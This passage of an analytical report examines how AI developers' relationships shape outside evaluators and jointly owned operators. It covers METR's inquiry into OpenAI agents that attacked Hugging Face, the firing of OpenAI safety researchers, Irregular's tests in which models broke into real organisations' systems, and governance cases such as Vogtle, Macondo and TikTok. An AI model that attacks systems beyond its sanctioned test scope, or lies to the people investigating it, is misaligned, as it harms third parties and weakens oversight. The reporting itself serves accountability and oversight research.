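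METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This gives up much of the comparability that a shared evaluator could offer the public. It also contradicts the prediction that a contractor has more freedom when its principals disagree. The four companies could hardly have agreed to stop METR from publishing a ranking, because the company that came out best would have welcomed it.

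That prediction assumes that principals must act together to discipline the contractor. Here, the company ranked last could have refused on its own to take part next time. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and presumably wanted all four companies to take part again. It may also have thought its evidence was too uneven for a fair ranking, but it mentions the comparisons while explaining how its relationships with companies affected the work.

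The partial report also fits poorly with the prediction that separate bargaining leads to either full release or silence. This is probably because the agreements let each company decide only about its own facts. No company could block the whole report, and one that withdrew would have removed only its own facts. If METR had been working for a single developer, that developer's withdrawal could have ended the project. Having several clients protected METR from this risk, although it also made a ranking harder to publish.

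METR itself disclosed most of the evidence against it here. An evaluator that held back more and was less open about its faults would have a cleaner record, so the pilot cannot show whether METR is more or less deferential than its competitors. METR does not say how many claims it left out or which companies they concerned.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents whose cybersecurity skills OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and, unusually, the terms of the inquiry and how it proceeded.

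OpenAI set the inquiry's dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides also agreed to exclude how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it was investigating the incident, and what it planned to fix. The investigators could therefore say very little about the company's conduct, though they could say a good deal about the agents'.

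The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in a second draft, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, selected by searching for agents that had used their main communication channel. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

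If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the investigators would have seen only about 22% of the transcripts they eventually used. That early set probably also overrepresented the agents most involved in the attack, since OpenAI had searched for signs of it. METR says both return visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly. It estimates that the final set of transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on that channel.

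The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. There was far too much text for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that these agents made errors, often saw events from the attackers' point of view, and might have lied without the investigators noticing.

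OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR says OpenAI made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions, except those the report notes.

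In September 2026, US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that he was troubled by reports of restrictions on independent auditing of the incident. His letter also accused the company of disclosing too little at first.

In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions but do not say which passages would have read differently, so readers cannot tell whether the concern only softened some wording or led them to drop an argument.

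METR had good reason to think about other developers. On 30 July, during METR's first visit, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic was already discussing an independent review with METR. METR was therefore writing about one developer's failure while negotiating access to investigate a similar failure at Anthropic, a rival developer.

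An evaluator with several clients risks less of its work by offending one of them, but this protection is weaker when the clients all dislike the same kind of report. Suppose an evaluator has four equally valuable clients, and a harsh report makes its subject 20 percentage points less likely to return. The evaluator expects to lose 5% of its work. If the report also makes each of the other three clients 5 points less likely to return, the expected loss rises to almost 9%. An evaluator with only one client would expect to lose 20%.

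The inquiry fits the prediction that a developer can gain influence by granting access that it can easily give. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Even at full price, the credits would have cost less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR had raised in the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*. METR could have paid for the computing itself, but it could not have got the transcripts or the interviews anywhere else.

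Other parts of the record fit the models less well. The effort model would predict little work from investigators whose pay did not depend on thoroughness, yet these three kept pointing out gaps until they had better data. OpenAI also twice invited the investigators back, when it could have let the inquiry end after two days with an incomplete set of transcripts. It had reasons to want the facts right, since it was using their work for its own report on the incident and faced a lot of public scrutiny.

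Those reasons may not apply elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face was public before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet by refusing outsiders access. A developer whose agents caused damage that nobody else had noticed could do so, and there would then be no report to compare with this one.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

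OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked productively with safety organisations. It did not say what information the three had mishandled, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

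The former employees dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

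Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denied leaking any. He said the dismissals were made on a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. Wang warned that other employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

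Both accounts connect the dismissals to contact with outsiders. The Wall Street Journal's first report, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, although OpenAI also said the misconduct went further. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals.

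Korbak had already written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and that he was glad he was allowed to say so. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed people simply for criticising it. But if Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, OpenAI dismissed the person whose job was to talk to METR without telling him what he had said wrong, which is hard to reconcile with enforcing a clear policy. To determine why OpenAI dismissed them, an outsider would need to know what each of them shared, whether anyone had authorised it, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

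The models treat a developer as a single decision-maker, so none of their predictions directly covers this situation, in which OpenAI's managers and its safety staff may want different things from an evaluator. The closest match is the earlier example of a developer that punishes a suspected leak and bears part of the damage itself. If the former employees are right, OpenAI's threat led to the loss of three experienced researchers and a good deal of bad publicity.

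The dismissals could affect evaluators even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct and the evaluators' contracts stay the same. Employees who do not know exactly what was prohibited may also avoid things that were allowed. The Hugging Face investigators depended on researchers who answered questions at short notice, and METR described those researchers as forthcoming. If the next group is more guarded, an evaluator may not notice, because a cautious answer can sound like one from someone who knows little.

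So far, OpenAI has not used the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, which the former employees Korbak and Balesni both worried it would do. METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring system still came out on 22 October, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The public attention may have helped, because ending the relationship that month would have seemed to prove the three right. METR also published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that autumn, so Anthropic evidently did not drop METR over its work on the Hugging Face attack either.

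This is not good evidence of how often developers punish staff for talking to evaluators, because these three people had public profiles and lost their jobs soon after a famous incident. An engineer whose manager quietly moved them to another project after a frank interview would probably not make the news. OpenAI may also have dismissed other people for mishandling information without anyone suspecting a connection to safety.

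### Irregular and its four customers

Unlike METR, Irregular is a company with investors. It raised $80 million in 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have used it to test their models' cybersecurity skills in simulated networks. In 2026, models from all four companies reached the internet during Irregular's tests and gained access to real organisations' systems.

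Anthropic's incidents began in April, and Google's took place in May. Anthropic found its own only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The companies explained the incidents differently.

| Company | First public account | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and checks that both sides could have done better |
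| OpenAI | 4 August | A misconfiguration in the testing environment |
| Meta | Early August | A misconfiguration in the testing environment |
| Google | 18 September | The model believed that the real sites were part of the test |

Anthropic took the largest share of responsibility. It had told its models that they had no internet access, and said neither it nor Irregular knew this was false. Either could have tested the environment beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the cause more briefly as a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment", which sounds much more like Irregular's fault.

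OpenAI (2026) said that Irregular had been running tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation and monitoring with outside testers. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said that Google had worked with its partner on changes the partner had made to its testing, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Google also said that it had not needed to announce the matter because its model had stopped by itself in every case.

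Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that internet access was unintentionally available. It attributes the best-known incident to "human oversight", because a fictional company in one test shared its name with a real website. It adds that the website was poorly secured and that models attacked it without being instructed to. Irregular plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers, which suggests that the two sides had never settled who should confirm that a test was isolated.

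Irregular called the cases a single underlying issue from a single test scenario, but Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the cybersecurity news site The Record that a shared cause is not the same as a single incident and that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's post (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). The post included no total number of incidents and no completion dates for the promised improvements.

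### Who knew about the other customers

No public record shows that any of the customers knew about another's incident before late July. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own incident two days later. Irregular says it informed all affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). By 4 August, Irregular had also told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers, although Anthropic's was already public. It is not known whether Anthropic, Meta or Google received the same information.

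The public learned much less. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether any customers besides the three that had come forward were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. If it had informed every affected developer in late July, it already knew that Google was affected. Google confirmed its incidents about six weeks later, after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

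Irregular may not have been free to answer. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, though Reuters does not say whose contract it was. Giving the number of affected developers could also have revealed a customer. Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, so if Irregular had said that four developers were affected when three had come forward, many people would have guessed that Google was the fourth.

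Irregular's claim in its August post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" is harder to excuse. Google did not confirm its incidents until September. Irregular may not have considered Google relevant, but readers would naturally have concluded that every affected customer had commented publicly.

This record partly fits the prediction that several principals check too little when each can benefit from the others' checks. Four wealthy companies relied on the same testing environment, and a fault went unnoticed for about three months. When Anthropic checked, Irregular passed the news on within days. Anthropic had a private reason to check, since it wanted to know whether its models had done what OpenAI's had. This fits the theoretical prediction that most checks come from principals with such a reason.

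But the fault was also very hard to find. Anthropic's three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If incidents were spread evenly, a customer that checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. If all four customers had done this and shared the results, their chance would have been about 16%. The rarity of the problem may therefore explain more of the delay than free riding does. Irregular also says that it usually had to finish a set of tests within 48 to 72 hours, which left little time for careful reading.

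The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models from several developers. On 25 July it began an evaluation in which models took unauthorised actions on the internet. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It then published the number of incidents and named the models involved. An evaluator that works for several developers can evidently still monitor its tests and report failures. However, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and it ran this test days after OpenAI's disclosure, when the field was on alert.

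Irregular is also a business that depends on developers for its income, unlike the institute, which is a public body. This might explain why the institute disclosed more, but the two organisations differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. There is no comparable record of a commercial tester with a single customer. Such a tester might have missed the same fault and had even less reason to disclose it.

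## Case records of jointly owned operators

None of METR's or Irregular's clients could vote on the evaluator's budget. The best records of owners with that power come from two nuclear reactors in Georgia, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and TikTok's American business. As with the municipal companies, these owners mostly chose to share ownership, so their records are better evidence of how particular rules work than of whether joint ownership is a good idea.

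### Four owners and a 90% vote

Four utilities own Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle nuclear plant. Georgia Power, part of Southern Company, held 45.7% and managed construction for all four. Oglethorpe Power held 30%, the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia (MEAG) 22.7% and the city of Dalton 1.6%, according to Simply Safe Dividends' *Southern Company Reaches Agreement to Continue Nuclear Project, Reducing Short-term Risk*.

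The owners' agreements listed "Project Adverse Events", including a rise in the estimated cost, after which construction could continue only if owners of at least 90% of the project voted for it. In August 2018, Southern Company announced that the reactors would cost another $2.3 billion, so the owners had to vote.

Georgia Power, Oglethorpe and MEAG each held more than 10%, so any of them could end the project alone, but Dalton could not. A high threshold gave the evaluator more freedom in the earlier voting example, but it had the opposite effect at Vogtle, where the project stopped unless the owners of nearly the whole project agreed to continue.

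The other three owners, who together held 70% of the project, voted to continue. Oglethorpe demanded a cap on future costs in return for its vote, the engineering magazine ENR reported. Cancelling would have hurt Oglethorpe too. It is a cooperative owned by 38 smaller ones, and Oglethorpe Power's *Form 10-K* (2024) describes contracts that require those members to pay their share of a plant's costs even if the plant is never finished. Oglethorpe was therefore threatening to make its own members pay for reactors they would never get. But the other owners also stood to lose their investment, Georgia Power most of all. All four reached a deal on 26 September.

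### One overrun, band by band

Southern Company's *Form 8-K* (2018) outlines a cost-sharing deal between the owners. They would split construction costs in proportion to their ownership until costs exceeded the latest estimate by $800 million. Beyond that, Georgia Power's share of the costs would rise in two steps. Once the forecast overrun passed $2.1 billion, each of the other owners would have a one-time option to tender part of its ownership to Georgia Power, which would in return pay the rest of that owner's construction bill.

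The table shows the calculation for a $3 billion overrun. It assumes that only Oglethorpe might use the option, and that owners who don't use it keep paying in proportion to their ownership.

| Part of the overrun | Georgia Power's share | Georgia Power pays | Oglethorpe pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $800 million | 45.7% | $366 million | $240 million |
| Next $800 million | 55.7% | $446 million | $196 million |
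| Next $500 million | 65.7% | $329 million | $95 million |
| Last $900 million, without the option | 45.7% | $411 million | $270 million |
| Last $900 million, with the option | 75.7% | $681 million | Nothing |

Without any deal, Oglethorpe would have paid 30% of the overrun, or $900 million. The bands reduce this to about $801 million, and the option reduces it to $531 million.

The owners would work out how much of the plant Oglethorpe would give up by comparing what each had paid. Georgia Power forecast its own costs at $8.4 billion, which implies about $18.4 billion for the whole project, or $21.4 billion after the overrun. Oglethorpe would get credit for 30% of all costs up to the point where the overrun reached $2.1 billion, because Georgia Power's extra payments in the middle bands count as Oglethorpe's. That credit is $6.1 billion, or 28.7% of the final cost, so Oglethorpe would give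 up about 1.3 percentage points. That share of the plant cost about $270 million to build, the same amount Oglethorpe saves. In effect, the option lets an owner sell part of its stake at cost, even if the plant is worth much less than it cost.

The deal also gave Georgia Power a stronger reason to control spending. An extra $100 million in spending would cost it $46 million in the first band, $66 million in the third, and the full $100 million if all three partners had used the option. If the reactors were finished on time and for less than the estimate, it would keep 60.7% of the savings. But the state regulator could let Georgia Power recover some of its costs from customers, so its shareholders would not necessarily bear all of the extra cost.

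### What the co-owners gave up

In return for this protection, the other owners lost much of their vote. A higher cost estimate would no longer trigger a vote, however large the increase. Oglethorpe thus gave up the trigger that had let it negotiate better terms. Georgia Power also gained the right to cancel the project at any time, including when a partner tried to use the tender option.

Some triggers remained, such as a regulator's decision to stop Georgia Power from recovering more than a certain amount of its costs. After such an event, owners holding 90% of the project would still have to approve continuing it. If only a majority did, work would go on for 30 days while the owners negotiated. If they did not agree, the project would end, and the majority would repay the others' costs for those 30 days.

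MEAG accepted a further condition in return for protection against a cash shortage. The Jacksonville Electric Authority, a Florida utility, was in court trying to escape its contract to buy some of MEAG's share of the power. Georgia Power promised up to $300 million if that dispute left a MEAG subsidiary unable to pay for construction, but MEAG would then have to give Georgia Power its vote on future adverse events. Georgia Power would then control 68.4% of the vote, though Oglethorpe could still block the project.

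### The lawsuits over the option

Oglethorpe Power used its option on 17 June 2022. In a later filing, it put its budget at $8.1 billion with the option and about $8.65 billion without it. The credit rating agency Fitch, quoted by The Bond Buyer, said the option would reduce Oglethorpe's stake from 30% to 27.5% and take away about 55 of its 660 megawatts. Oglethorpe was therefore saving roughly $10 million for each megawatt it gave up.

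The same month, MEAG sued Georgia Power to have a court clarify how much of the construction cost Georgia Power had to bear and whether MEAG's subsidiaries could exercise the option, according to MEAG Power's *2022 Annual Report* (2023). The two sides settled within the year. Dalton also tried to exercise its option, and Georgia Power (2023) listed Dalton's and Oglethorpe's notices, "including related litigation", among the risks to the project.

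Oglethorpe settled in October 2023. The American Nuclear Society, citing the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, reported that Georgia Power would pay Oglethorpe $308 million for past costs, an estimated $105 million for the remaining work, and 66% of any further overruns. Oglethorpe would keep its full 30% share of the plant. If these figures are right, it received about three-quarters of what it had expected to save.

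The formula's result depended on which costs counted. The 2018 outline excluded costs from events beyond the owners' control, some legal fees, and changes that other owners requested. An owner just below the $2.1 billion mark had a lot to gain from arguing that another $50 million belonged in the total, and Georgia Power had an equal incentive to dispute it.

### A quarter of an oil well

BP operated the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for itself and two partners. BP owned 65%, Anadarko Petroleum 25%, and MOEX, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui, 10%. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean. A judge later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels.

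Partners in an oil well usually sign a joint operating agreement, which typically leaves daily decisions to the operator but gives the partners data from the well and a say over large expenses. Accounts of the penalty case do not make clear exactly what Anadarko and MOEX could see or veto at Macondo. In a statement reproduced in Offshore Engineer's *Anadarko hit with US$159.5 million Macondo fine*, Anadarko maintained that it was a "non-operating investor" with no role in the events that caused the spill. The judge, Carl Barbier, agreed that it had not been negligent.

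Anadarko was liable even though it was not at fault. In 2012 Barbier held that BP and Anadarko were liable for civil penalties under the Clean Water Act because they owned the well. Both companies appealed, arguing in part that the oil had escaped through failed equipment on Transocean's rig. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2014, according to Insurance Journal's *BP, Andarko Must Face Fines for Gulf Oil Spill* (2014). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) wrote that the government had almost never sought penalties from non-operating owners before this case.

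Fault did affect the size of the penalty. Barbier could have fined Anadarko up to $1,100 a barrel, or about $3.5 billion. In November 2015 he fined it $159.5 million, or $50 a barrel. Davis Wright Tremaine says he reached that figure mainly by weighing the seriousness of the spill against Anadarko's lack of culpability. Barbier also considered the $4 billion Anadarko had already paid BP.

| Partner | Share of the well | Paid to BP | Pollution penalties |
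|---|---|---|---|
| Anadarko | 25% | $4 billion | $159.5 million |
| MOEX | 10% | More than $1 billion | $90 million |

BP's partners, Anadarko and MOEX, paid BP far more than they paid in penalties. Both settled with BP before Barbier found in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent. Joint operating agreements commonly make the operator bear its partners' losses in cases of gross negligence, so the two companies might have paid less by waiting for the ruling. But they might also have spent years in court, potentially liable for much more.

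The lower penalty for a passive owner can discourage partners from reviewing the operator's plans. Suppose a spill would cost a partner $4 billion, and a review would cut the chance of a spill from 1% to 0.8%. The review would save the partner $8 million on average. But if a court would charge a partner an extra $1 billion for having seen the plans and missed the fault, the expected extra penalty would also be $8 million, and the partner would gain nothing from the review. Nobody has shown that Anadarko or MOEX reasoned this way, but a lawyer could reasonably advise a future partner to do so.

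### Oracle's three roles at TikTok

TikTok's American joint venture began in January 2026, after a long dispute over whether its Chinese parent, ByteDance, threatened US national security. The venture's managing investors are Oracle, the Emirati investor MGX and the investment firm Silver Lake, each with 15%, according to Silver Lake. Fortune (2025) reported from an internal memo that ByteDance would keep 19.9% and affiliates of its existing investors would hold 30.1%. Other new investors own the remaining 5%.

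ByteDance and affiliates of its existing investors together hold exactly half the shares, although they need not vote the same way. The memo also provided for a seven-member board with an American majority. The board's composition may therefore matter more than the shareholdings, but the public descriptions do not specify which decisions need more than a simple majority.

Oracle, one of the venture's owners, also runs the system that holds American users' data and hosts the venture's recommendation algorithm in its cloud. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Oracle is also the "trusted security partner" that audits whether the venture complies with its agreed National Security Terms. It therefore audits a business it partly owns and, presumably, some of its own work.

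Oracle's role as host probably creates a bigger conflict of interest than its ownership stake. Suppose an audit finds a fault that will cost $40 million to fix. If the venture's own software is to blame and the venture pays, Oracle loses $6 million through its 15% share. If Oracle's hosting is to blame and Oracle has to pay, it loses all $40 million and its reputation as a cloud provider suffers. Accenture has a similar conflict at Anthropic but does not own part of the system it examines.

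Oracle has some reason to be strict, since a national security scandal could damage its investment and its relations with the US government. It also knows the system well. But it is unclear from the public descriptions what happens if Oracle's audit conflicts with its commercial interests. An auditor without a stake in the hosting contract could examine the part of the system where that conflict might arise, and Oracle could still audit the rest.

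ByteDance's 19.9% stake is too small to control the TikTok venture, but the venture licenses its algorithm from ByteDance, as Axios reported in *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, which should reduce ByteDance's influence over what those users see, but it will still depend on the licence.

### The AI developers' own ventures

In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a company, owned jointly with investors, that would help businesses adopt its AI. These companies are the nearest thing in AI to jointly owned operators, but they are closer to consultancies than to the deployment operators described earlier, because their engineers mainly build systems for clients. The announcements list the owners but not the rules for votes, vetoes, removal of managers or exit.

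OpenAI has 19 partners in its Deployment Company, according to *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised OpenAI on the deal. The little that is known about control comes from unnamed sources. One, cited in Fiegerman and Singh's *OpenAI finalises $10 billion joint venture with PE firms to deploy AI*, said that OpenAI would own a majority and control the company. The partners invested more than $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion. If they had bought ordinary shares, $4 billion would have given them about 29%.

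The private equity investors in OpenAI's deployment venture may not have bought ordinary shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* relays a *Financial Times* report that they would get a guaranteed return of 17.5% a year and OpenAI would get shares with extra votes. Reuters could not confirm either detail. On $4 billion, that return would be $700 million a year. Like the owners who take a flat payment in Khalil and colleagues' model, investors with such a guarantee would have little reason to monitor the company, or to ask whether a deployment was safe, unless an accident threatened the guarantee.

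Anthropic's company is called Ode. Investing News Network's *Anthropic, Blackstone, and Hellman & Friedman Introduce Ode with Anthropic* (2026) lists its other backers as Goldman Sachs, General Atlantic, Leonard Green & Partners, Apollo Global Management (unrelated to the evaluator Apollo Research), GIC and Sequoia Capital. Anthropic also plans a European consultancy with the buyout firm Hg, according to The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026).

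Some of Ode's clients will be companies that its backers own, so some of its owners will also indirectly be its customers. Suppose a backer owns 10% of Ode and half of a client. If Ode overcharges that client by $10 million, the backer gains $1 million as an owner of Ode and loses $5 million as an owner of the client. The backer would have good reason to call Ode's managers directly rather than wait for a board meeting. Ode's owners would then no longer act only as a collective principal, but through the mixture of joint votes and separate pressure described earlier.

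Anthropic, a part owner of Ode, supplies its main technology and some of its engineers, and helped choose the other owners. If Ode's engineers found Claude unsuitable for a particular hospital, Anthropic would lose a sale, and Ode would have an unhappy owner. The investors would have their own reasons to care about the hospital's business, but they would probably need Anthropic's help to judge whether the engineers were right.

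### Limits on the operator's discretion

Votes limited Georgia Power only while something could trigger them. The trigger in 2018 was a cost estimate, which is relatively easy to check because Georgia Power had to file regular construction reports with the state regulator. The owners of an AI operator could similarly require a vote after a serious incident that the operator must legally report, or after an outside evaluator finds that a safeguard has failed. A vaguer trigger, such as "unacceptable risk", would let the operator avoid a vote by denying that the risk was unacceptable.

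A veto lets an owner block a plan but not revise it. Oglethorpe could vote to stop construction, but not to choose a cheaper contractor or a better schedule. It used the vote to negotiate over money. An owner worried about an AI system's safety might likewise use a veto to get a larger share of the profits and let the system run unchanged. The owners could prevent some of this by giving the veto to an independent safety director who is barred from trading it for financial terms.

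Audit rights help only an owner that wants to know what an audit would find. Macondo suggests that knowing more can increase a passive partner's legal liability. At TikTok, Oracle has plenty of access but also a commercial interest in the result. An AI operator's owners could jointly pay an auditor that none of them supplies or individually employs, and their contract could entitle every owner to the full report. Otherwise, an owner that knew about a danger might sell its stake to another owner that did not.

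Removing the operator is hardest when it is also the largest owner. Suppose owners with more than half the shares could dismiss the operator. BP, with 65%, could block its own dismissal at Macondo, while Oglethorpe and MEAG, with 52.7% between them, could together dismiss Georgia Power at Vogtle. If the operator could not vote on its own dismissal, Anadarko would hold 71% of the remaining shares at Macondo and Oglethorpe 55% at Vogtle. Either could then dismiss the operator alone, which might replace one dominant owner with another. Requiring both a majority of the remaining shares and the agreement of two owners would avoid this.

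The right to remove an operator is also of little use without a plausible replacement. Few companies could take over a half-built reactor or, without the developer's help, a customised AI system. If the developer both supplies the model and manages the operator, its partners may be able to dismiss the managers but still depend on the developer for the model. The contract could require the developer to keep supplying it for a year, for example, but a new operator might still struggle to get prompt technical help from a company that had just lost the job.

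The right to exit gave Vogtle's smaller owners some protection without requiring them to run anything. The exit formula relied on construction costs, which can be measured, but the owners still went to court. AI operators have no equally good measure of safety, so an owner that left over a safety dispute would have to negotiate a price with partners who thought the problem was exaggerated. A contract could set the price in advance, but a generous price would tempt owners to invent safety concerns whenever they wanted their money back.

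Anadarko and MOEX were directly liable under the Clean Water Act because they owned part of the well itself, but investors in most AI ventures own part of a separate company and usually risk only what they put in. If an operator with $500 million in assets caused $5 billion in damage, an investor with 20% would normally lose its stake but not owe another $1 billion for its share of the damage. That gives it less reason to supervise the operator than a partner in an oil well has. Requiring insurance could restore some of the pressure on the operator to be careful if insurers inspected it and charged more for careless work.

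Leaving a nuclear construction site idle for a month is extremely expensive, but an operator can often switch off an AI system one day and restart it the next at little cost. Owners therefore don't need to vote before a shutdown, and a vote would be too slow if a model were attacking a customer's network. They could let the operator, the developer or a safety officer stop the system alone, and require a vote only to restart it. A 90% threshold for that vote would let a minority owner hold out for money, as Oglethorpe did, while a simple majority could let a developer with 51% restart the system over everyone else's objections. A threshold of 60%, or a majority that must include at least one owner other than the developer, would require the developer to persuade another owner that the problem had been fixed.
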